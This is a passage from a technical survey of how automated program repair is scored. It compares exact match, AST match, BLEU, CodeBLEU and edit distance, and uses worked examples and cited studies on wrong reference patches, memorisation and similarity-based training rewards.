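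The largest distance between a developer's edit and a tool's edit is in Chart-3, a bug in the charting library JFreeChart. A time series stores its smallest and largest values, and when the program copied part of a series, the copy kept the old extremes. The developer reset both to NaN at the start of the copying method, so that the program would rebuild them as it added each item. SimFix instead edited the method that adds an item, 430 lines away, to call a third method that resets the extremes and recalculates them from all the items so far. Both patches give the copy the same extremes, but SimFix's requires more computation because every added item triggers another pass through the list.

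Patches that produce the same results can still need different amounts of computation, and this is common among newer patches too. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) timed alternative fixes that all passed the tests for the same bug. In 42% of 262 cases, the number of instructions executed differed by more than chance would explain.

Wang and colleagues also asked whether some bugs are more likely to get unusual fixes. For bugs where a tool reproduced the developer's patch, that patch averaged 2.3 lines. Where the tool made a different edit in a different place, the developer's patch averaged 5.7 lines (p = 0.008). For the 33 patches that made a different edit in the same place, the average was 2.7 lines, which isn't significantly more than 2.3. A longer fix plausibly leaves more room for alternatives, but the evidence is weak. The 5.7-line average comes from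 only ten patches, and the researchers ran twelve such tests, so a strict correction for multiple testing would require a p-value below about 0.004.

### Why 25% is probably too low for language models

The older tools had little freedom to differ from the developer's patch. One of the ten, jKali, can only delete statements, force a condition to true or false, or insert a `return`. Another, jGenProg, reuses code from elsewhere in the same program. When a tool can make so few kinds of edit, a correct patch is likely to match the developer's, and all five correct patches from these two tools did. Nopol, which uses a logic solver to construct new conditions, produced four correct patches, none of which matched the developer's.

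The sample is also biased towards matches. Wang and colleagues used a version of the tool AVATAR that had received the exact location of each fault, and all 26 of its patches edit the same place as the developer's. The tools' authors had judged their patches by comparing them with the developer's, so they were less likely to label a fix correct if it took an unfamiliar approach.

*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* covers 257 patches from 14 tools, all labelled correct by the tools' authors. Of these, 160 match the developer's patch apart from formatting and comments. The other 97 (38%) differ from it but were considered equivalent. Ten of the 97 later turned out to be wrong, so exact match rejects 87 of the 247 correct patches (35%).

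The share of correct patches that exact match rejects can be much higher when a language model rewrites a whole function. *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (Shirafuji, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case. It used programs that students had submitted to an online judge, a website that tests solutions to programming exercises. The reference for each faulty program was the same student's later, accepted version. As a baseline, the researchers retrieved the most similar accepted program for the same exercise from their training data. Every retrieved program was correct, because the judge had already accepted it, but exact match rejected all except the 8.46% that were identical to the reference. The retrieved programs differed from the faulty ones by 37.5 characters on average, compared with about 11 for the students' own corrections. The researchers' trained model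 changed only 8.5 characters on average and matched the reference 44.48% of the time.

Peng and colleagues provide the best recent figures for real projects. In August 2026 they ran four models as agents on bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of issues in Python projects, and SWE-bench-Live, which adds newer issues. Because they were also measuring running time, they used the 339 bugs that had one short, repeatable test that doesn't read or write files. They compared each patch that passed the tests with the developer's patch by AST match on whole files, also ignoring documentation text, so patches matched more often than they would have as raw text.

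| Model | SWE-bench: passed | of these, same as developer's | SWE-bench-Live: passed | of these, same as developer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 220 of 230 | 48% | 76 of 109 | 26% |
| GPT 5.6 | 208 | 40% | 70 | 31% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 207 | 40% | 75 | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 206 | 35% | 70 | 29% |

Between 44% and 74% of the passing patches differ from the reference. Some of these will be wrong, which would lower the share of correct patches that exact match rejects. But for that share to fall to the older tools' 25%, about 25% of the passing patches would have to be wrong for Qwen on SWE-bench-Live, where the share of matches is highest, and 36% for Claude on SWE-bench, even if every match is correct.

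The models don't converge on some other standard fix either. On SWE-bench, no two of them produced the same patch in more than 36% of the bugs that both solved. In 38 of the 339 cases, all four models passed with four different patches, none of them the developer's. One or two more reference patches per bug would help with some of these cases, but not with bugs that already have five different solutions. Peng and colleagues note that their comparison can still count two patches that do the same thing as different, for example when one moves the logic into a helper function.

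### When the missed patches change the ranking

A score that misses many correct patches can still be good for comparing models, provided that it misses the same share for each. If every match is correct, then

exact matches = correct patches × (1 − share missed)

With the same share missed throughout, all the scores shrink by the same factor and the order stays as it was. *ComBench* offers a way to test this, because Li and colleagues judged by hand whether each patch that compiled also kept to the developer's intent. These are the three models with the most correct patches when given the location of the fault, out of 200 build failures:

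| Model | Judged correct | Exact matches | Share of correct patches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82 | 40 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 48 | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68 | 41 | 40% |

GPT-5 fixed the most builds but had the fewest exact matches of the three models. If exact match had rejected 40% of each model's correct patches, the counts would have been about 49, 44 and 41, the same order as the number of builds fixed. At the actual rates, GPT-5 would have needed 99 correct patches to exceed Gemini's 48 exact matches. The last column assumes that every exact match is correct, so if a few are wrong, the true shares are higher.

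GPT-5 and Claude differ by only one match, which another run could easily reverse. Gemini's lead of eight matches is less likely to be due to chance. Gemini's and GPT-5's shares of correct patches that exact match rejects differ by 17 percentage points, a little over twice the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) if the patches are treated as independent. Two smaller models in the same study also swap places, with Qwen3-32B producing more correct patches than Qwen3-30B (42 to 40) but fewer exact matches (22 to 26).

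A model's habits can make a correct patch differ from the developer's. A model that tends to add a safety check to the right edit fails *ComBench*'s containment rule each time it does so. Style can also vary with how people run the same model. Li and colleagues describe a broken conditional expression, `a ? b`, that is missing its second branch. A model that had to answer in one go turned it into `a && b`. An agent kept the original form and added the missing branch, so at most one of the two fixes can match the developer's text.

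Matching also reverses rankings in the other two collections. Among the tools that Wang and colleagues studied, JAID has 25 correct patches and ACS has 17, but only 14 of JAID's are identical to the developer's, against 16 of ACS's. On SWE-bench-Live, Claude Opus 5 solved 76 bugs and Qwen 3.8 Max solved 75, but by AST match Qwen would lead by 42 to about 20. On SWE-bench, Claude comes first by either measure. So a scorer can't use the share of correct patches missed on one benchmark to correct the scores on another.

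### When almost nothing matches

Exact match can't be used to rank models when they all score very low. Yang and colleagues trained a model, SeCuRepair, to fix vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions, and tested it on projects outside its training data. They left exact match out of their main results because every model they compared scored under 5%, which was too low to tell the models apart.

Four reviewers with at least two years' experience in software security and C or C++ assessed patches for 309 vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability had one patch from SeCuRepair, one from the general-purpose model GPT-4o and one from VulMaster, an older repair model. The reviewers saw these in random order next to the developer's patch, and rated how similar each was to it in meaning, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (exactly the same).

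| Rating | SeCuRepair | GPT-4o | VulMaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 179 (58%) | 154 (50%) | 62 (20%) |
| 4 or more | 55 (18%) | 50 (16%) | 15 (5%) |
| 5 | 31 (10%) | 19 (6%) | 3 (1%) |

Yang and colleagues use the first row and call these patches "workable drafts". Comparing that row with exact-match scores below 5% makes exact match look worse than it is, because the row includes patches rated 3. A 3 means a partial fix, either incomplete or containing unnecessary logic, and exact match is right to reject an incomplete fix, which may leave the vulnerability open. A 4 means the patch closely follows the reference in meaning but does it differently, which is nearer to what "correct" means elsewhere. If only patches rated 4 or higher count, people still accept over three times as many SeCuRepair and GPT-4o patches as exact match could have, but there may be no gap for VulMaster.

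The cutoff also affects the comparison between the systems. SeCuRepair leads GPT-4o by 25 patches in the first row and by 5 in the second, so most of its lead consists of partial fixes.

The reviewers rated similarity to the reference, so their scores, like exact match, can penalize a correct patch that fixes the bug in a different way. Suppose a developer stops an overflow by rejecting long inputs, and a model stops it by enlarging the buffer. Both patches may be sound, but they behave differently, so a reviewer who followed the instructions would have to give the model's patch a low rating.

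## Wrong or uninformative patches that exact match accepts

Because exact match rejects so many correct patches, researchers often read the score as a lower bound. If 16% of a model's patches match the reference, they conclude that at least 16% are correct. Maddila and colleagues read their score at Meta this way. The conclusion is safe if every match is a correct patch. If some matches are wrong, it depends on how precision compares with recall, because

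exact matches ÷ correct patches = recall ÷ precision

The score overstates the number of correct patches when precision is lower than recall. For the older Java tools, exact match accepted about 75% of the correct patches, so the score would no longer be a lower bound if more than 25% of the matches were wrong. When a model writes patches much like the developers' own, recall is higher, so a smaller share of wrong matches is enough to make the score too high.

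Exact match is certain to have 100% precision only if the reference patch fixes the whole reported bug without breaking anything and the comparison covers the whole change, but either condition can fail.

### A reference patch that fixes part of the bug

Suppose that, according to the bug report, `mean` should return 0 for empty generators as well as empty lists and tuples. A generator is a Python object that produces values one at a time and has no length. The developer commits the same patch as before, which returns 0 if `not xs` is true.

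Python treats every generator as true, even one that will produce nothing. A generator therefore passes the new check, and `len(xs)` then raises an error. Both of the project's tests pass because they use lists.

Candidate A is identical to this patch, so it still counts as a match, but none of the six original candidates is now correct. B, C and D crash on generators too. E returns 0 for an empty generator, but only because it returns 0 for every generator. The exact-match score is 17%, while the share of correct patches is 0%.

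Now add a candidate K that does fix the whole bug:

```diff
 def mean(xs):
+    xs = list(xs)
+    if not xs:
+        return 0
     return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

Exact match rejects K because of its first line. The score and the true share are now both one in seven, so the bound holds again, but the matching patch is not the working one.

### How often developers' fixes are wrong

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes for bugs that surfaced after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. For concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, the figure was 39%. In 27% of the incorrect fixes, the developer had never edited the files involved.

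These rates come from old operating-system code, and benchmark builders filter their references, so the rates don't apply directly to benchmarks. But if 20% of a benchmark's references were wrong, and a model was equally likely to match right and wrong references, 20% of its matches would be wrong. That is close to the 25% at which the bound fails for the older Java tools.

*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) gives three common reasons why a security fix is incomplete: the developer was misled by the surface appearance of the crash, overlooked similar modules with the same fault, or introduced a new error. An overlooked module is hard to see in a benchmark because the reference patch looks complete and the remaining fault is in code the patch doesn't change.

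Some researchers no longer treat the developer's patch as the right answer. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) had experts judge patches. They could consult the developer's version but didn't have to agree with it, because official fixes often stop a crash without removing its cause. Still, the developer's patch is difficult to do without entirely. The same team used it to define the correct place to edit in a preliminary study of 24 bugs.

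### Attacks that survive the official fix

A more direct way to test a reference patch is to apply it and then attack the program. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) did this in *P2PATCH* for 101 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ projects. Their main aim was to build a repair system that attacks its own patches, and they needed an independent way to score it.

They wrote attacks by hand. Each was an input or a small test program, with a command that ran it and checked for the harmful effect. They ran every attack on the vulnerable version and on the officially fixed version. If an attack worked only on the vulnerable version, the official fix had stopped it. They called attacks that worked on both versions residual. They counted timeouts and failed builds as inconclusive, since a program that doesn't run can't show whether a fix works.

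For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, they found at least one residual attack, and 66 in total. One is in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could contain a file name such as `../escape.txt`, which made the library write outside the chosen folder. The 2016 fix rejected any path that didn't begin with the folder's own path. Shortened, the 2016 check and its 2025 replacement are:

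```java
if (!path.startsWith(dir))                     // 2016
if (!path.startsWith(dir + File.separator))    // 2025
```

If the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the first check rejects `/tmp/x/escape.txt` but accepts `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which is outside the folder but begins with the same characters. The second check requires a slash after `target`. A benchmark built from the project's history between the two fixes would have recorded the faulty check as the right answer.

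Iranmanesh and colleagues then traced what later happened to such gaps, and could settle the history of 23 with confidence. The projects had closed 14 of them, a median of just over two years after the official fix. The plexus-utils gap took nine and a half years. Twelve of the 14 closing commits, or the issues they refer to, name the same defect, so the projects closed those gaps deliberately. The researchers ran the attacks against the later code for 8 of the 14 and confirmed that it blocks them. The other 9 gaps were still open in August 2026, and the researchers reported them to the projects.

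The 40 in 101 isn't an estimate for vulnerability fixes in general, because the researchers chose vulnerabilities that they could reproduce. Even for this set, it could be too high, because some residual attacks call a library function directly and an outside attacker may have no way to reach it. It could also be too low, since the researchers could only count the gaps they thought to look for. The 14 that the projects closed themselves are the strongest evidence.

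Residual attacks are those that still work after the official fix, so a copy of that fix would block none of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, writing a patch in one pass without seeing any attack, blocked 42% of them on average. In plexus-utils, its patch blocked the one that the 2016 fix had missed. Exact match would reject such a patch because it differs from the official fix, but would accept a copy of the faulty fix.

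### Matches that cover only part of the change

A scorer can accept a wrong patch by comparing too little of it, even when the reference is sound. Under *ComBench*'s containment rule, a candidate matches if the developer's diff contains all of the candidate's edits. Suppose the developer had committed K. Candidate A adds two of K's three lines, so it would match under this rule, although it still crashes on generators.

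Comparing only the changed lines can accept a patch that puts them in the wrong place, and this happens with real code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a test in which GPT-5.2 had to recall the fix for a bug in Django's login code. (SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had checked.) The fix adds two lines that stop the login attempt if the username or password is missing. GPT-5.2 produced the same two lines, and OpenAI calls its answer the exact reference patch.

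GPT-5.2 added the same lines as the developer, but put them at the top of the function instead of further down. Between those two places, Django looks for the username under whatever name the project uses for it, such as `email`. Code that passes only `email` and a password has no `username` until that step, so GPT-5.2's version would refuse the login. Exact match would accept this patch if it compared only the added lines, but not if it compared whole functions.

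Placeholders can hide a wrong name, just as they hid the wrong order in `b - a`. In one *ComBench* case, GPT-5 replaced an undefined error constant in OpenSSL with `ERR_R_INTERNAL_ERROR`, a general one from nearby code. The developer's fix reported a bad key share. These two patches also differ in other ways, so they wouldn't match. But if two patches differed only in the constant, and the scorer numbered the names in each patch separately, both constants would become `VAR_1`. The scorer would then count the generated patch as a match, even though the program would send the wrong alert to the computer at the other end of the connection.

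A patch that matches the reference at the function level can also lack an edit that the function needs outside it, such as a new import or helper. The patch may then be worse than the original bug, because the function can crash on inputs it used to handle.

Commits that mix a fix with other work are also a problem for datasets that count each changed function separately, as Tufano and colleagues' does. If the developer fixed `mean` and renamed a variable in another function in the same commit, the dataset contains two "bugs". A model that predicts the new variable name gets credit for repairing a function that had nothing to repair. The unrelated part of a commit can also contain a new fault, which an exact match would reproduce. Li and colleagues reduce this risk in *ComBench* by discarding changes to files that the failing file doesn't depend on, but unrelated edits in the remaining files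 stay in the reference.

### Five matches and four correct patches

In *ComBench*, Qwen3-32B worked as an agent on OpenSSL's 19 build failures and produced five exact matches but only four correct patches. The exact-match count is therefore not always a lower bound on the number of correct patches.

The containment rule is the most likely cause. A patch can include enough of the developer's edits to make the failing build compile but leave out the ones that made the program behave properly. Removing whitespace is another possible cause, because whitespace occasionally matters in C. `#define F(x)` defines a macro with a parameter, while `#define F (x)` defines `F` as the text `(x)`, and the two become identical without the space. The reviewers may also have misjudged a good patch. A misprint is less likely, since the totals for this model, 38 correct patches and 20 matches, agree with the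 figures for the four projects.

This is the only such result among 44 combinations of model setup and project, but wrong matches could be more common than that. They are easiest to notice in OpenSSL. Over all 11 setups, it has 75 patches judged correct and 66 exact matches, so exact match misses few correct patches there, and a single wrong match can be enough to make a setup's matches outnumber its correct patches. On the compiler project LLVM, GPT-5 has 48 correct patches and 21 matches. Several of those 21 could be wrong without it being visible in the totals. Finding them would require comparing the verdicts patch by patch.

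### Correct matches that come from memory

A matching patch can be correct and still be weak evidence that the model can fix bugs. If the reference patch was in the training data, the model may have memorized it. The exact-match score is then still a lower bound on the share of benchmark bugs the model fixed, because the patch is correct, but it overstates how well the model would do on new bugs.

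OpenAI looked for this kind of contamination in SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 the description, reference patch and tests for each task, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer contained, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the reference patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI gives examples but no count of affected tasks, so its results can't be used to correct a score. Also, a model that can recall a patch under repeated questioning may not do so when it is asked to fix the bug.

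The examples vary in how strongly they suggest that a model had seen the patch. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code that a fix had deleted from Astropy, an astronomy library. Those lines were in the public code before the fix, so Opus could have learned them from the repository without seeing the patch. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task number and returned a Django patch with the right file and line numbers, which it could hardly have produced without seeing the patch or something very close to it.

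The edit in that Django patch would prove nothing by itself. The bug let usernames end in a line break, because `$` in a Python search pattern also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, and most programmers who know the difference would make the same change.

### Why length matters

A verbatim match points to memory only if the model would have been unlikely to write the same text without it:

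odds of memory after the match = odds before × (chance of a match with memory ÷ chance of a match without it)

Suppose a scorer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model remembers a given patch, and assumes that if it does, it will reproduce the patch exactly. If the fix changes `<` to `<=` and a capable model would find it 90% of the time without remembering it, a match raises the chance that the model remembers the patch to only 11%. Suppose instead that the patch has 20 places where a programmer could reasonably have written something else, and that a model that doesn't remember it makes the developer's choice 70% of the time at each. If the choices are independent, that model makes all 20 with a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, so a match raises the chance of memory from 10% to over 99%.

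The 70% figure is invented, and real choices aren't independent, since a model that picks up a project's style gets many of them right together. The chance of an exact match depends on the number of free choices rather than the number of lines. Deleting a long block involves almost none, while wording a comment or an error message involves many, as does an edit that the task gives no reason to make. One SWE-bench Verified task describes a single fault in a function of the mathematics library SymPy, but the developer's patch fixed three, so a model could match the whole patch only by also fixing two faults that the task didn't mention.

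Most scorers remove comments before comparing patches. This is sensible for judging a fix, but it discards some of the best evidence of memorization, so they should keep the raw outputs to check for it. A failed match doesn't rule out contamination. GPT-5.2 had memorized the two lines of the Django login fix but put them in the wrong place, so a whole-function comparison would have recorded an ordinary failure.

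### Separating the training and test projects

Researchers can control which data a model has been trained on if they train it themselves. Yang and colleagues trained three older repair models (VulMaster, FAVOR and CodeT5) on BigVul, a dataset of C and C++ vulnerabilities, and split the data in two ways. They first divided the functions at random, so one project could supply both training and test data. They then kept all the functions from each project in the same set. They also left out a component of VulMaster that had been trained on fixes from some of the test projects.

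When the projects were separated, exact match fell by 88% to 90% relative to the random split, while CodeBLEU, which gives partial credit for similar code, fell by only 21% to 30%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned surface patterns of particular projects rather than how to repair vulnerabilities.

The size of the drop doesn't prove this, because exact match magnifies small losses in accuracy per token. Suppose a fix has 20 tokens. A model that gets each token right 98% of the time gets the whole fix right 67% of the time. If its accuracy per token falls to 88%, it gets the whole fix right only 8% of the time, which is also a drop of 88%. The two test sets also contain different functions, and one set may be harder. Still, the comparison shows that an exact-match score from a random split can be far higher than the model would get on a new project. For a tool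 that a company trains on its own code, separating the projects would be too strict, since the tool is supposed to learn the company's coding habits. Training on older fixes and testing on newer ones would be fairer.

Yang and colleagues also took ten bugs that the models had repaired correctly under the random split and renamed some of the variables. The models then failed on 40% to 70% of them. In one case, VulMaster had added the right check on a variable called `plenbytes`, but after the researchers renamed the variable `nbytes`, the model added an irrelevant function call and left the vulnerability open. Ten bugs is a very small sample, and one researcher judged the results, but a model that had learned to repair the fault should still have succeeded after the renaming.

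## Softer comparisons with the reference

Exact match gives zero to a candidate with one wrong character, a candidate that deletes the whole function, and a correct patch that differs slightly from the developer's. A similarity score instead gives partial credit based on how much of the reference a candidate reproduces. This doesn't fix exact match, because correct patches aren't reliably more similar to the reference than wrong ones, as the `mean` candidates show.

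### Edit distance and BLEU by hand

Token edit distance, d(X, Y), is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns X into Y. Li et al. (2022), in *CodeEditor*, report the count itself. Dividing by the longer text's token count and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity:

edit similarity = 1 − d(X, Y) ÷ max(length of X, length of Y)

Not counting line breaks and indentation, the reference version of `mean` has 22 tokens and the faulty version has 16. Candidate F, which is the faulty version unchanged, needs six insertions to become the reference (`if`, `not`, `xs`, `:`, `return` and `0`), so it scores 1 − 6/22 = 0.73.

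BLEU counts shared sequences of tokens. For each length n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-token sequences that also occur in the reference. A sequence that occurs twice in the candidate counts twice only if the reference also has it twice. Then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the candidate's length and r is the reference's. Without it, a candidate with only a few tokens that are certain to match could score 100%.

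All 16 of F's single tokens and all 15 of its pairs occur in the reference, as do 12 of its 14 triples and 10 of its 13 sequences of four. The other five sequences span the point where F omits the check for an empty list. The fourth root of the product of these four proportions is 0.90, BP is e^(1 − 22/16) = 0.69, and BLEU is 0.62, or 62 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

The table adds candidate L, which has the developer's check but divides with `//` instead of `/`. In Python, `//` rounds the result down, so `mean([1, 2])` returns 1 instead of 1.5. L still passes both of the project's tests.

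| | Candidate | Correct | BLEU | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | identical to the reference | yes | 100 | 1.00 |
| L | reference with `//` for `/` | no | 87 | 0.95 |
| D | `if xs == []: return 0` | no | 76 | 0.83 |
| B | `if len(xs) == 0: return 0` | yes | 70 | 0.81 |
| C | `return sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0` | yes | 67 | 0.55 |
| E | `try` and `except Exception` | no | 66 | 0.57 |
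| F | unchanged | no | 62 | 0.73 |

Any cut-off on either scale that accepts B and C also accepts L and D. D scores higher than B only because `xs == []` is shorter than `len(xs) == 0`. Making no change to the code scores higher on edit similarity than the correct candidate C.

L differs from the reference by one character, but it gives wrong averages for many lists that the faulty code handled correctly. C rewrites the only line in the function body and works. A similarity score counts how many tokens differ without measuring how those differences affect the program's behaviour. Namavar, Nashid and Mesbah (2021), in *A Controlled Experiment of Different Code Representations for Learning-Based Program Repair*, studied bugs where this matters most, such as swapped arguments and wrong operators. One example from the Angular.js project calls `setTimeout(delay, fn)`, although the function expects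 `fn` first. The faulty call and the fixed one share four of their six tokens in the same positions, so the faulty call has an edit similarity of 0.67 to the fix.

### CodeBLEU

*CodeBLEU* tries to make BLEU more sensitive to such differences by averaging four scores:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df

BLEU_weight compares single tokens and gives the language's keywords, such as `return`, five times the weight of other tokens. Match_ast is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate's syntax tree once the leaves, which hold the names, are removed. It gives partial credit, whereas AST match requires identical trees. Match_df is the corresponding share for data flow, which records where each variable's value comes from.

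The data-flow part catches some errors that the other parts miss. In one example from the paper, a function averages an array but returns the wrong variable. Its BLEU is 95.47. Its tree score is 100 because the trees are the same once the names are removed, but the data flow differs. The data-flow part doesn't help much with `mean`. Counting only the variable `xs`, the reference has four data-flow items, one for each place where `xs` appears, all leading back to the parameter. B, C, D and L have the same four, so they all get full marks for data flow, whether or not they are correct.

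CodeBLEU can also give fairly high scores to code that doesn't compile. In another of the paper's examples, the candidate lacks a closing brace and uses an undeclared variable. The four component scores are 75.43, 74.91, 61.90 and 66.67, which average 69.73. The paper starts with equal weights but later recommends 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, so a CodeBLEU score should be reported with its weights.

To test the measure, ten judges rated the outputs of several systems from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) on 50 examples per task. On bug fixing, exact match correlated most closely with the human ratings, at 0.999, against 0.979 for CodeBLEU and 0.923 for BLEU. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only three systems and all three measures rank them in the same order. The BLEU figure is also doubtful, since the system scores printed in the paper give a correlation of about 0.98. The paper's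 explanation for exact match's high correlation is that these small fixes usually have one natural form, and the judges rated the outputs against it.

### The score for returning the bug

Most fixes leave most of the code alone, so similarity between whole functions mainly rewards a model for copying its input. The CodeXGLUE baseline that returns the faulty method unchanged has no exact matches, but Lu and colleagues also reported its BLEU:

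| Method | Short methods: BLEU | Exact match | Medium methods: BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code unchanged | 78.06 | 0% | 90.91 | 0% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 76.76 | 10.0% | 72.08 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | 77.21 | 14.7% | 89.25 | 3.7% |
| CodeBERT | 77.42 | 16.4% | 91.07 | 5.2% |

On the short methods, copying the buggy code unchanged gets a higher BLEU score than every trained model. On the medium methods, only CodeBERT scores higher than copying, by 0.16 points. An incorrect repair lowers a model's BLEU score, and copying avoids that risk.

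The baseline rises with the length of the code. If the bug is one wrong token in the middle of a 50-token function, returning the function unchanged scores about 95. With 100 tokens it scores about 97, although the bug is just as serious.

A system can have a high BLEU score and still produce very poor repairs. In the *CodeBLEU* experiment, the weakest bug-fixing system had a BLEU score of 90.35, but an exact-match score of only 3% and an average human rating of 1.4 out of 5. The best system had a BLEU score of 92.80, an exact-match score of 17.6% and an average rating of 2.0. Its exact-match score was almost six times that of the weakest system, although their BLEU scores differed by less than 2.5 points.

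In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues (2022) compared six similarity measures with developers' ratings of generated Python code to see how large a score difference has to be to be meaningful. For one-line answers to programming questions, no measure could reliably predict which of two models people would prefer if the scores differed by less than five points. For a set of very uniform classes, a difference of two points was enough. Neither dataset consists of patches, so these thresholds don't carry over directly, but the scores of the three trained models in the short-method column are within 0.7 points of each other, which is less than either threshold.

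Copying doesn't always beat trained models. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) used the same baseline for revising code after a review comment, and copying got a BLEU of 58.75 with no exact matches. The three trained models scored between 77 and 83, and BLEU ranked them in the same order as exact match. A paper that reports similarity should also report the copy baseline, because a BLEU of 77 is clearly better than copying on one of these datasets and worse than copying on the other.

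CrystalBLEU, a variant of BLEU, removes token sequences that are common across code before it counts the overlap. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) removes the 50 most frequent. This reduces the credit for boilerplate such as `) :`, but the function's own names and expressions that appear in both the faulty and fixed versions still count.

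### Comparing only the edited lines

A more direct remedy is to compare only the lines the two patches add. F adds nothing, so its score falls to zero. L's score also falls, from 0.95 to 0.38 by edit similarity, because L replaces a line the developer left alone. But B and D now tie at 0.50, and C's score drops to 0.14 because C puts the check inside the `return` line. Removing the unchanged code makes the score more sensitive to every difference, including harmless ones.

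The remedy also fails when the fix modifies a line instead of adding one. In the `setTimeout` example, a patch that reformats the faulty line but leaves the arguments in the wrong order would still share most of its tokens with the developer's line.

The target output differs between datasets, which affects any similarity score calculated on them. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair through Fine-tuning and Prompt Engineering* (Paul, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) uses two collections of fixes made after code review. In one, the target is the whole fixed method. In the other, it is only the snippet that replaces the marked faulty part, or a special marker for "nothing" if the developer deleted that part. A model that copies its input would therefore get a high similarity score on the first collection and a low one on the second.

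### What edit size can measure

If two patches both work, a reviewer will usually prefer the one that changes less code. A graded score is easier to justify for measuring this. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took 400 Python problems with known solutions and inserted one or two small bugs into each solution, so that undoing the change was the smallest repair. Half of these repairs change a single token, and none affects more than two lines. In one case, GPT-5.4 fixed an off-by-one error by deleting five lines and adding 60, including input checks and other features that the task didn't need. Its version passes the same five tests as the one-line fix.

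They measure unnecessary change as

excess = d(candidate, faulty code) − d(reference, faulty code)

where each d is the token edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. This uses the reference differently from BLEU or edit similarity, because it compares the sizes of the two edits and not their wording. For `mean`, the developer's patch has a distance of 0.27 from the faulty code, B has 0.38 and C has 0.20. C's excess is therefore −0.07, so the candidate with the lowest edit similarity makes the smallest edit.

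To find out whether developers see it the same way, three annotators with five to ten years' experience compared 100 pairs of patches. Both patches in a pair repaired the same program and passed all its tests. The annotators didn't know which models had written them or how they had scored. They chose the patch that was easier to review and the one that was more faithful to the original code. The table shows how often each measure agreed with the majority:

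| Measure | Easier to review | More faithful to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Excess edit distance | 94.8% | 96.9% |
| Added cognitive complexity | 72.7% | 69.2% |

Cognitive complexity counts branches, nesting and similar features that make code hard to follow. The percentages leave out pairs where the annotators had no majority preference and, for complexity, also pairs where both patches scored the same. Two annotators agreed about ease of review on 84.0% of pairs and about faithfulness on 92.3%, so edit distance matches the majority about as often as could be expected. The annotators were acquaintances of the researchers, and the bugs were small and artificial, so the agreement may be lower on real projects.

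Edit distance can measure how reviewable a working patch is, but this study can't show that edit distance identifies working patches, because every patch studied had passed the tests. Leaving the code unchanged gives the shortest edit but repairs nothing. Even among passing patches, a large excess doesn't always mean wasted changes. One annotator checked 100 correct repairs with a high excess and found that 79 had unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes, and four were unclear.

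The result also depends on the reference being minimal. If a mined patch combines a fix with a cleanup, the reference edit is larger than the fix requires, and an overlong candidate could then have an excess of zero.

Zhu and colleagues show two cases where CodeBLEU disagrees with edit distance, though they didn't compare CodeBLEU with the annotators' choices. In both cases, o4-mini made the smaller edit but renamed some variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. CodeBLEU scored the rewrites as more minimal because renaming a variable stops every token sequence that contains it from matching.

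### Similarity as a training reward

Graded similarity has another use, in reinforcement learning. This method trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, giving each attempt a number called a reward, and making the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 in this way on bug reports and fixes from GitHub. The model saw a report and the full text of the relevant files, and wrote 16 attempts at a fix. Each attempt received

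- −1 if its format was wrong
- otherwise, the similarity between its patch and the developer's, from 0 to 1

The similarity score comes from SequenceMatcher, a standard Python tool. It finds the longest block that two texts share, then repeats the search in the text to the left and right of that block. The score is 2M ÷ T, where M is the amount of matching text and T is the combined length of both texts. For the tokens of the added lines in `mean`, the faulty candidate D scores 0.71 and the correct candidate B scores 0.63. Training a model on this bug with this score would therefore favour D.

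Wei, Duchenne and colleagues also trained a version with exact match as the reward, where an attempt in the right format got 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Both versions learned the format about equally well, but the one with graded rewards became better at repairing bugs, as measured by tests. The average exact-match reward was still close to zero at the end of training. This matters because the training method compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same bug. If all 16 have the right format and none matches, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from them, whereas graded similarity still ranks them. That ranking can be wrong about some pairs of patches and still be useful, as long as the patches it ranks higher are better on average.

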